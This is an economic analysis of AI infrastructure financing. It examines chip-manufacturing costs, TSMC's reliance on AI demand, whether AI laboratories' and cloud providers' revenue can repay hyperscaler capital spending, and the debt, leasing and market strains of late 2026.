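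Spending on frontier training, which is growing about 3.5-fold a year, is far above what a fixed V would justify. So AI has restored proportional desire among the companies that buy the most chips, and they are betting that each step will be worth more than the last. Whether they are right depends on their customers' behaviour, which can be checked in the revenue figures.

### The rising cost of each step

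Engineers have to do more research for each improvement than they used to. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide progress into two factors:

growth in chip density = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Transistor density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. To estimate the effective number of researchers, the economists added up the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the wage of skilled workers. This number rose 18-fold. Because density kept growing at the same rate, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, or by 6.8% a year.

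The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. When the economists weighted each company's research budget by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, the factor was 8. A broader measure gave 26. For Intel alone it was 347, but Intel was a young company with only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects its own growth. The main risk with the other estimates is that they miss some early research, which would make the increase in research look too large.

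Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a sceptical note on the study, objects to the word "harder". By its estimate, chips had become tens of millions of times denser, and the next doubling would add as many transistors as all the earlier ones together. An increase of about 20-fold in the number of researchers seems modest by comparison. This is a fair point about what to call the trend, but anyone deciding whether to pay for the next doubling has to compare its cost, which has risen, with the sales it will bring.

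The same figures give an idea of what a frozen research budget would do. Suppose that research gets harder only because chips have already improved so much, an explanation that Bloom and colleagues themselves suggest. Then with a constant number of researchers, the growth rate after t years is

35% / (1 + 0.068 × t)

After ten years, density would be growing about 21% a year and doubling every 3.3 years instead of every two. Progress would slow gradually.

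Chip factories, or fabs, have become more expensive too. A new fab costs about $100 million for the old 180-nanometre process and $10 billion for a 5-nanometre one, according to *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023). These names once referred to the size of a transistor but now mainly mark the generation. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) puts the most advanced fabs at $15 to $20 billion. Thompson and Spanuth found that the cost of a leading fab had grown 11% a year over 25 years, or 13% a year when the cost of developing the process is included.

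At 13% a year, the cost of a fab doubles in a little under six years, rather than the four years of the "second Moore's law" that chip makers joke about. Forecasts of fab costs have often been too high. *Why Quantum Information Processing*, written in 2003, extrapolated the trend to a fab costing $40 billion by 2010. In 2017 the American trade association's estimate for a next-generation fab was about $7 billion.

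Chips can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive, as long as the factories run at full capacity. If a factory costs 13% more each year but puts 41% more transistors on every wafer (the disc of silicon from which chips are cut), its cost per transistor falls by about 20% a year. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* explained in the late 1990s that transistors got cheaper, even though the price of a factory doubled with each generation, because companies made so many of them. A factory running at half capacity has twice the fixed cost per chip.

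Larger wafers could also have spread the costs. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, agreed to aim for wafers 450 millimetres across instead of 300, with 2.25 times the area. Equipment makers would have had to redesign most of their machines for three main customers, who would then have needed fewer of them. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits on wafers, suspended its work on the larger size in 2013, and the industry later gave up the plan. The equipment makers' situation was close to Naik's case of the 30 rich buyers, because their customers had plenty of money but would not buy enough units.

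The number of companies with a leading-edge fab fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four in 2014–16, and one of those four, GlobalFoundries, then abandoned the next generation. The chip market had grown about 5% a year while fixed costs grew 13%, so the survivors covered the difference by taking over the customers of the companies that left. If 25 equal companies become four over 14 years, the average market share grows 14% a year. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) puts TSMC's share of the contract manufacturing market at 55% in 2021.

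This can go on only until one company is left. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if the trends continued, this would happen between 2026 and 2032, when building one new factory for each generation would cost the whole industry's yearly revenue. They offered this as proof that the trends could not last, and expected manufacturers to slow down dramatically within about ten years.

### Specialised chips and a divided market

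Thompson and Spanuth had a second reason to expect a slowdown. For decades nearly everyone used the same general-purpose processors, so every buyer of a PC or server helped pay for the next generation. A specialised chip, which does fewer things but does them faster, had to compete with those processors and cover its own design costs. In 2018, producing one with the latest process cost about $80 million.

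While ordinary processors gave 48% more performance per dollar every year, waiting for the next one was usually better than building a specialised chip. A specialised chip that was 100 times faster paid off only if its maker sold about 83,000 of them, and a chip that was twice as fast had to sell about a million. Between 2008 and 2013, performance per dollar improved by only 8% a year, and at that rate the break-even points fall to 15,000 and 81,000 chips.

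Specialised chips therefore become attractive as soon as progress in general-purpose processors slows. Users who switch no longer pay for general-purpose processors, which then improve even more slowly, so more users leave. Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to split into a fast lane, for users with enough demand to justify their own chips, and a slow lane for everyone else. They expected this split to leave less money in total for progress.

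The predicted split has happened, and AI now runs on graphics processors and on chips that Google, Amazon and others design for themselves. But demand for these chips has been large enough to pay for leading-edge manufacturing. The market has divided much more in design than in manufacturing, because most of these companies use the same factories. Orders for Google's chips and Nvidia's both help TSMC pay for its next process. TSMC, Samsung and Intel were all still competing at the leading edge in late 2026, and the predicted dramatic slowdown has not happened, although new generations arrive less often than every two years. TSMC began mass production of its 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025 and plans to start on the next full generation in 2028.

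### Who pays for the leading edge now

TSMC includes AI chips under "high-performance computing" when it reports revenue by product type. That category made up 57% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and smartphones 30%, according to the company's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026) reports shares of 68% and 21% a year later. The 68% is an upper limit for AI because the category also includes processors for PCs and game consoles, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*.

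TSMC's total revenue rose 41% over that year, from $33.1 billion to $46.7 billion. Revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, therefore grew from about $18.9 billion to $31.8 billion, which was around 95% of the company's growth. Smartphone revenue stayed at just under $10 billion.

TSMC will spend $60 to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, about 35% of its expected revenue, and analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, according to *台积电法说会* (Zhang 张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's October results. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way. One of them, a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, should start mass production in the first half of 2028, so TSMC is paying now for orders it expects in two years.

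*台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng 郑, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said supply was far short of demand and customers kept raising their orders. Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. Even so, TSMC will not adopt ASML's most advanced printing machines until 2030, when Wei expects them to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

Memory makers have come to depend on AI in a similar way. An AI processor needs stacks of fast memory beside it, and the main suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, now make this memory in factory space they once used for PC and phone memory. They have less protection than TSMC if orders fall, because ordinary memory is close to a commodity and its price can drop quickly.

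Almost every AI company uses TSMC, so the failure of one would do it little damage. A general fall in AI spending would be much worse. If orders for high-performance computing halved, TSMC would lose about a third of its revenue, and smartphone sales would have to grow 2.6-fold to replace it. Other customers are unlikely to replace much of the lost revenue. Data centres and armed forces pay extra for the densest and most efficient chips, while carmakers tend to use older and cheaper processes, as *Nanomodular Electronics* explains. Phone makers want the newest process and share its development cost with AI companies, but they have not increased their spending at TSMC in the past year.

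Research would be easier to protect than construction in such a slump. TSMC's operating expenses, which include research, are 7.8% of its revenue, or about $15 billion a year at the current rate. It held $126 billion in cash and securities in September 2026, according to AlphaSense. Before debts and dividends, that would cover more than eight years of operating expenses but only two years of building at the 2026 pace. TSMC would probably cut new factories first, and the next generation of chips would still arrive, though perhaps later and in smaller numbers.

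## Whether AI revenue can repay the spending

Chip makers will keep getting orders only while their customers can earn back what they spend. A data centre can do this over the life of its equipment, but each year it has to bring in enough to recover part of the outlay and pay investors what they could have earned on similarly risky investments elsewhere.

### What a trillion dollars has to earn

Banks use the same calculation for mortgages. If equipment lasts n years and investors require a return of r a year, the owner needs equal yearly payments of

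payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Take $1 trillion of capex, a little less than analysts expect the five hyperscalers to spend in 2027. Suppose that 60% buys servers lasting five years, that 40% buys buildings and networks lasting twenty, and that investors require 10%. Then the yearly payments are

servers: $600 billion × 0.264 = $158 billion

buildings and networks: $400 billion × 0.117 = $47 billion

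The total is about $205 billion a year, before power, staff and any profit above the required return. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia processors costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to power and maintain. At that ratio, $1 trillion of equipment costs $44 billion a year to run, which raises the total to about $250 billion a year.

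The result depends heavily on how long the chips last. Excluding running costs, it is $288 billion a year if they last three years and $170 billion if they last seven. Heat wears chips out and newer models make them obsolete, but, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, owners can move older chips to less demanding work.

Chip life also affects reported profits, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its expected life as depreciation. A $600 billion outlay becomes a yearly expense of $120 billion if spread over five years, or $200 billion if spread over three. A company that assumes five years when its servers last three reports too much profit at first and has to write off the difference later.

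Equal payments also assume that an old chip earns as much as a new one. If new chips offer 30% more computing per dollar each year and rents fall to match, the servers have to earn $238 billion in their first year and $83 billion in their fifth. That brings the first-year total to $285 billion, almost the same as with a three-year life. In May 2026, however, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% so far that year because supply was tight.

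### How the years add up

Each year's purchases must be paid off over several years, so the total annual payment grows as long as companies keep buying. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, puts the five hyperscalers' capex at $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. It uses forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027, and the 2027 figure is the paper's own estimate. The table applies the mortgage formula to these figures, assuming that each year's purchases start earning the following year.

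| Year | Capex since 2024 (billions) | Revenue needed, 3-year chips | 5-year chips | 7-year chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $226 | $65 | $46 | $38 |
| 2026 | $607 | $175 | $125 | $103 |
| 2027 | $1,362 | $393 | $280 | $232 |
| 2028 | $2,452 | $652 | $503 | $417 |

If chips last three years, servers bought in 2024 no longer count toward the 2028 requirement. All the figures exclude running costs, but they include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The five companies already spent $155 billion in 2022. Subtracting that amount from every year lowers the 2028 requirement from $503 billion to about $376 billion.

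The revenue needed to repay the spending would keep rising even if capex stopped growing. If capex stayed at $1 trillion a year, repaying five years of purchases would take more than $1 trillion in revenue a year.

### What customers pay now

Companies often report annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales recent sales up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI put it near $45 billion in May, and Fortune (2026) put it at $47 billion. By 31 October it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic calculates the figure from 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions.

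Revenue in Anthropic's accounts supports these figures. It was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, then $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, which is between the run rates of over $65 billion in July and about $71 billion at the end of September.

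Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but does not seem to have slowed further since. The run rate rose by $10 billion in October, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). That is a monthly increase of 14%, which would compound to 48% over a quarter.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to compute that the company had to rent at short notice. Nolan reports that such compute costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and that $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss. Without those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, down from 19%. Price cuts and discounts reduced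 its revenue growth by about $600 million. Data-centre owners could therefore charge more for computing while Anthropic was charging less for its models.

OpenAI is further from covering its costs. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in that quarter. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) puts its operating loss at about $10.9 billion, so the company spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

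Reports of OpenAI's revenue run rate differ. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported recurring revenue approaching $70 billion in late September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put it at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, with quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's own projections. The lower figure fits the accounts better, because a run rate of $70 billion means $5.8 billion a month, and September would have had to bring in more than half of the quarter's revenue.

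The cloud companies, which rent out computing, take in far more. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $46 billion for Amazon's cloud unit, an annual rate of $133 billion for Microsoft's Azure, and growth of 103% at Google Cloud. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure that quarter. But much of this is unrelated to AI, since the clouds also host websites and databases, and the companies do not report AI revenue separately.

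### Counting each dollar once

Adding the laboratories' revenue to the clouds' would count some money twice. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays $60 of that to Amazon for computing. The two companies report $160 of revenue, but the customer paid only $100. The industry figures may also contain some double counting, because Anthropic rents data centres from SpaceX and *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that both have joined the ten largest cloud providers.

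One sound way to test whether AI revenue can repay the spending is to compare what final customers pay with the combined costs of the AI laboratories and the cloud companies. Comparing only the cloud companies' revenue with their own costs is easier, but it treats money from a laboratory's investors as if it came from customers. When OpenAI pays its cloud bill with newly raised capital, the cloud company's revenue is real, but nobody has yet shown that users will pay for the computing.

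Revenue is still well short of what the first method requires. If chips last five years, repaying the spending since 2024 takes $280 billion in 2027, or $184 billion after subtracting the companies' earlier level of capex. Adding running costs raises the range to roughly $225 to $340 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $131 billion a year at their latest rates, and they also have to pay their staff from that revenue.

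The two developers do not have to repay the whole buildout, though. Epoch AI estimates that they used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts, which can bring in a good deal of money that is not counted as AI revenue.

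The second method gives a better result for the builders. Capex by the four largest spenders rose 22% in the third quarter to $210 billion, according to Fitzgerald, so it was about $172 billion in the second. At 25 cents a year for each dollar, including running costs, the second quarter's spending has to bring in $43 billion a year. Cloud spending was $143 billion in the second quarter, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off*, and $168 billion in the third. That $25 billion quarterly increase comes to $100 billion a year, more than twice the $43 billion needed.

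These figures cover only one quarter, and part of the increase may come from the newly ranked providers. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 equals about 7% of the cloud market's annual revenue at the current rate, so cloud providers could lose OpenAI as a customer and keep most of their revenue, but they would find it harder to keep growing at this pace.

### The case that data centres pay quickly

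Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy argue that worries about short chip lives are partly mistaken because owners get their money back so fast. A chip that repays its cost in a year is still a good investment if it lasts only three years. Major cloud providers advertised a $4.5 million rack for rent at between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. The economists conclude that a fully used data centre repays its cost in about a year, though their figures imply five to eight months.

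The price is the weakest part of this estimate, because advertised rates are for customers who rent by the hour, while large customers negotiate discounts in return for long commitments. On the assumptions used above, the rack needs to earn about $1.2 million a year, and the advertised rents are six to nine times that. If customers typically paid those rents, the $381 billion of capex in 2025 would have added more than that amount to yearly sales, which is over half of today's entire cloud market. Most customers probably pay much less, but rents would have to fall far below the advertised rates before a well-used data centre lost money.

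The same economists also consider the opposite mistake of building too little. If demand outgrows capacity, a laboratory has to raise prices or give users worse service, and may lose them to competitors. Anthropic is a mild example. It lost its operating profit in the third quarter partly because it had not secured enough computing in advance.

### What the spending says about expectations

Wachter and Wachter instead start from the capital spending and ask how much more productive AI companies would have to become to justify it. Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what people believe or want from what they choose.

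In the model, companies buy equipment until another dollar's worth would earn just enough to cover wear and the required return. The stock of equipment they want is then proportional to productivity. The $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022 represents annual spending before the boom. If this only replaced equipment wearing out at 25% a year, the stock was worth $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion.

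Suppose productivity then rises by a factor x. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027, the companies have to replace one year's wear on the old stock, expand it by a factor of x, and replace three years' wear on the new stock. With capex of $2,452 billion over those years,

620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x) = 2,452

which gives x ≈ 2.7. The required return does not appear because it affects the desired stock in the same way before and after the jump.

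In this model, the AI sector's yearly output rises from $870 billion to about $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027. Owners of capital receive a third of output, so they get about $490 billion of the increase, close to the $503 billion that the mortgage formula requires for 2028. The economists find that this single jump would raise American output by about 5% by 2030. Estimates built up from the tasks AI can do are much lower. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years.

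Even if the companies are right, capex may not keep growing, because exponential growth would require productivity to keep jumping. In the paper's moderate scenario, productivity jumps once but not again. Yearly investment then falls to $441 billion by 2031, 60% below the estimate for 2027, because the companies have the equipment they want and only need to replace it.

The factor of 2.7 measures what managers expect. It follows from assuming that the investment will at least break even, so it can't also be evidence that the investment will do so. Wachter and Wachter say this and give the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s as a case where managers were wrong. The same method, applied to those networks in 1999, would also have implied a large jump in productivity.

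Managers can also overbuild without misjudging the technology. If five companies each expect to win 40% of the market, together they will build for 200% of it, though each decision may look sensible to the company making it. To check whether this explains the result, the economists repeated the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. The implied productivity factor ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so every company was acting as if productivity had at least doubled. One company's enthusiasm therefore can't explain the result, though all of them may be too enthusiastic.

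### Attempts to detect a bubble

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, propose checking AI companies from several directions, including the path of share prices, the amount of publicity and whether capex pays for itself. Their payback condition is

AI revenue ≥ capex / L + operating costs + r × K

where L is the useful life of the equipment, r the cost of capital and K the capital invested. It is a relative of the mortgage formula that puts more of the burden at the start. For the $1 trillion example, it requires $240 billion in the first year, before operating costs, and less each year after that as K shrinks.

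Wang and Chen describe these tests but do not run them, so their conclusion that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics" is a judgement based on other people's evidence. The evidence for a revolution consists of chip makers' revenue, experiments in which AI made workers more productive, and genuine shortages of chips and power. The evidence for a bubble is that capital spending has grown faster than sales in some parts of the industry, and that businesses report in surveys that they struggle to turn trials into profits. Wang and Chen see the most risk in private laboratories, speculative data centres and small companies that resell other people's models. They see less risk in the profitable chip makers, but warn that customers may place duplicate orders during a shortage and cancel them when it ends.

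The best-known estimates of a shortfall come from David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In 2024 Cahn took Nvidia's expected yearly sales of data-centre chips, $150 billion, and doubled them to cover buildings, power and other costs. He doubled the result so that the companies using the chips could earn a gross margin of 50%, which meant that AI needed to bring in $600 billion in revenue. Cahn's generous estimate of AI revenue at the time was $100 billion, leaving a shortfall of $500 billion.

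The same method would now give a figure of about $1.2 trillion, based on the Nvidia data-centre sales of $75.2 billion that Wang and Chen cite for a single quarter in early 2026. The method is a useful rough check, but it measures what one year's chips must earn over their whole life. Comparing that with one year's revenue overstates the gap while purchases are growing quickly. Spread over five years, $1.2 trillion is $240 billion a year, before any return on the capital. Cahn's warning becomes more accurate as growth slows, because yearly revenue then has to match the full cost of each year's chips.

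### Figures that would settle it

If chips last five years, the revenue needed in 2028 to repay the spending and cover running costs is about $460 to $610 billion. If frontier laboratories use half of the capacity that year, their customers will have to pay $230 to $305 billion for computing alone. Anthropic and OpenAI would reach that range if their combined revenue roughly doubled, but they would need more to cover staff and other costs. The approximate thresholds below follow from these calculations.

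| Figure | Latest value | Passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI | $131 billion | Over $300 billion in 2028 | Under $230 billion in 2028 |
| Yearly cloud revenue gained per dollar of the previous quarter's capex | 58 cents | Stays above 25 cents | Stays below 25 cents |
| Rent for an existing chip | Up about 30% in early 2026 | Falls slowly | Falls by a quarter or more each year |
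| Operating result per dollar of revenue | Anthropic −3 cents, OpenAI −$1.09 | Both positive | Losses grow along with revenue |

Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all on computing, and some agreements require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year, so Anthropic's revenue has to grow by nearly half from October's rate just to cover them. Justifying the $965 billion at which investors have valued the company would take revenue of $345 to $450 billion in 2030, according to PitchBook (2026), a financial data company.

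## Where the money comes from, and how the supply could dry up

The owner of a data centre buys the chips at the start and collects from customers over the following years, so somebody has to finance the chips in the meantime, even if the customers are certain to come. Until recently the largest builders could do this with money from their own businesses, but their spending has been growing about three times as fast as the cash those businesses bring in.

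### Capex against cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. In filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. After that, free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) would be negative, and the companies would have to spend their savings, borrow or sell shares. The estimated date could shift by a quarter either way, depending on the starting point chosen for the cash-flow trend.

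The third-quarter results came out in October:

| Company | Capex, third quarter | Free cash flow | Capex plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | −$42.4 billion over twelve months | $220 billion, unchanged |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195 to $205 billion, unchanged |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Positive | Cut by $5 billion over late deliveries |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135 to $145 billion, low end raised |

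Capex overtook operating cash flow at Alphabet and Meta sooner than expected. Epoch AI's trends had pointed to early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of that year for Meta. Temporary causes explain some of the difference. Alphabet tied up $17.4 billion during the quarter in unsold stock, unpaid customer bills and similar items (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Without that, its operating cash flow would have exceeded its capex by about $8 billion. Meta had to pay for legal settlements as well as data centres, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). But Alphabet's capex had more than doubled in a year, so an ordinary quarter would only have delayed the shortfall.

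Amazon's shortfall averages $10.6 billion a quarter. With Alphabet's and Meta's, the total is about $22 billion, so Microsoft would have needed a surplus of that size to keep the four companies' combined free cash flow above zero. Oracle, the fifth company, had already fallen below zero on Epoch AI's trend. The group was therefore close to crossing zero in the quarter Epoch AI had named, though Microsoft still had a surplus.

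If both trends continued from there, the share of capex that outsiders would have to fund after t years is

outside share = 1 − (1.23 / 1.7)^t

which is 28% after one year and 48% after two. The four companies were spending at a rate of about $830 billion a year in the third quarter. Starting from that figure, they would need about $390 billion of outside money a year later and about $1.1 trillion the year after. These are extrapolations, and successful AI products would raise cash flow faster than 23%. If outside money dried up completely and capex could grow only as fast as cash flow, the compute these companies buy would grow 1.23 × 1.3 ≈ 1.6 times a year instead of 2.2. It would double every 18 months or so rather than every ten or eleven.

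The research firm TrendForce expects capex at nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026 and another 60% to over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. It had earlier forecast 50% growth for 2027. The revision adds about $96 billion, but part of that probably reflects higher component prices and payments that buyers make before delivery, neither of which adds computing that year. Memory, for example, has become more expensive. *微软，业绩全面超预期* (财联社, 2026), a Chinese report on Microsoft's results, says that rising memory and storage costs pushed up computer prices and hurt sales of devices and Windows licences.

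### Borrowing, selling shares and renting

Bonds are the simplest way to raise the difference. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade ratings, which mark them as unlikely to default. Morgan Stanley forecasts nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt of every kind worldwide, according to Minevich's Fortune opinion piece *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (2026).

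A company never has to repay money it raises by selling shares, but its existing owners then own a smaller part of the business. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet announced an $84.8 billion share sale in June, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from new shares and $28.7 billion from new bonds and, unusually, bought back none of its own stock. Selling shares gets more expensive as the share price falls. After an 11% drop, a company has to issue 12% more shares to raise the same amount.

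Leases let a company use a data centre without borrowing to build it. Typically, a special purpose vehicle (a company created for one project) borrows the money and builds the data centre. A hyperscaler signs a long lease or guarantees the debt, and the lenders rely on that promise. Little cash changes hands at the signing, so Epoch AI's comparison of cash flow with capex leaves out most of these commitments. According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031.

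The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' total financial exposure at just over $4 trillion. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists what this covers: the existing debt of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, plus their leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. The total is much larger than what the companies have borrowed, and they may never have to pay out on some of the guarantees.

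Companies with weaker credit often turn to private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly instead of buying bonds on a public market. Few of these loans trade, so outsiders can't easily tell when lenders begin to doubt them. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that private credit's role in AI infrastructure is expanding.

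Some lenders take the chips as security, which protects them only while the chips hold their value. Suppose a fund lends $70 against $100 of chips and the borrower repays an equal part each year for five years. After a year the borrower still owes $56. If new chips offer 30% more computing per dollar by then, buying the same computing power costs about $77, and the lender is safe. At the 91% improvement of 2025, it costs only $52, less than the remaining debt. A shortage can keep the resale price higher than that, as it did in 2026, but a lender cannot count on a shortage when borrowers start to default.

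In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory and the laboratory buys $10 billion of chips, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales but has the same amount of cash as before, because it has in effect swapped chips for shares in the laboratory. The swap can be a good one, but the sales are not evidence that the laboratory could have raised the money elsewhere.

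The supplier can also guarantee a customer's payments instead of providing cash. Minevich reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a campus in Ohio for OpenAI, one of its customers. That is more than Nvidia's data-centre sales for a quarter in early 2026. The guarantee makes the campus cheaper to finance, because lenders can rely on Nvidia for the payments if OpenAI stops making them. But OpenAI would be most likely to stop paying in a general slump, when Nvidia's sales would be falling too.

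### One loan from April to November

CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing on Nvidia chips, sold $2.75 billion of bonds in April 2026. Demand was strong enough for it to increase the size of the sale. The bonds pay 9.75% interest, or about $268 million a year. Nvidia had also promised to buy, through 2032, any capacity CoreWeave could not sell, so it was supporting lenders' confidence in its own customer. By the end of June CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

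On 14 October CoreWeave's April bonds traded at 81 cents on the dollar, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). Someone who paid $81 would receive $9.75 a year, or 12% of the price, plus $100 at maturity, for a total yield of over 15%. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% the same day. In early November another of its bonds, due in 2032, yielded more than 16%, according to Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026).

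The price of insurance against a default tells much the same story. Insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost 5.47% of the amount per year at the end of June and 8.81% on 12 October. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, the usual assumption, the October price implies

chance of default within five years ≈ 1 − e^(−5 × 0.0881 / 0.6) ≈ 52%

Minevich cites a figure of nearly 63%, which corresponds to an insurance price of about 12%. Such figures are higher than most investors' own estimates because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk.

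None of this changed what CoreWeave owed on its existing bonds. It still paid 9.75% on those from April, and it told MarketWatch that its backlog "more than supports" all its debt obligations. But borrowing another $2.75 billion at 15% would cost $413 million a year in interest, instead of $268 million at 9.75%. David Royal, the chief investment officer of the financial firm Thrivent, pointed out that many such companies borrow for fairly short periods and cannot refinance at 15%.

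A rise in investors' required return from 10% to 15% would hurt even a project with guaranteed customers. By the mortgage formula, yearly payments on $1 trillion of equipment and buildings would rise from $205 billion to $243 billion, or 18%. A data centre whose customers have signed for a fixed price may not be able to pass that increase on, so its owner can have good reason not to build it even when its capacity is already sold.

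### The markets in autumn 2026

Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October. According to IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value* (2026), the company was worth about $5.88 trillion at the peak and $4.31 trillion by the close on 9 November, when its shares had fallen 26.6%. Cedar News' *Nvidia Loses About $2.5 Trillion in Market Value in 45 Days* (2026) put the value at $3.31 trillion on 20 November, which would make the fall more than 40%. That figure comes from a small outlet, but it fits a very bad week in the wider market, when companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion. Dow Jones reported on 26 November that prices had partly recovered.

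Doubts about AI spending were only one cause of the fall in Nvidia's share price. *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) also lists a board investigation into Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of its chips had reached China, and high inflation figures. Huang resigned on 12 November. The fall is therefore a poor measure of how much faith investors had lost in AI.

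The reaction to the hyperscalers' results is easier to interpret, because investors favored the company that least needed their money. Alphabet's cloud revenue had doubled, but its shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading, wiping out over $280 billion of value. Some investors were worried about slow growth in search, and others about Alphabet paying for AI with shareholders' money. Amazon's shares fell 7% after it gave a cautious sales forecast and reported its cash outflow (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft's shares rose about 2%. It still had positive free cash flow and had spent $5 billion less than analysts expected.

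In the bond market, the strain was greatest among the weakest borrowers. Between early May and 13 October, the extra yield on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, rose from 9.04 to 12.67 percentage points above US government debt. For high-yield, or "junk", bonds in general, it was only 3.16 points. But government yields had risen too, so even a company with perfect credit was paying more to borrow. The US Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September for the first time since 2023, and ten-year government bonds yielded about 5.19% in mid-October.

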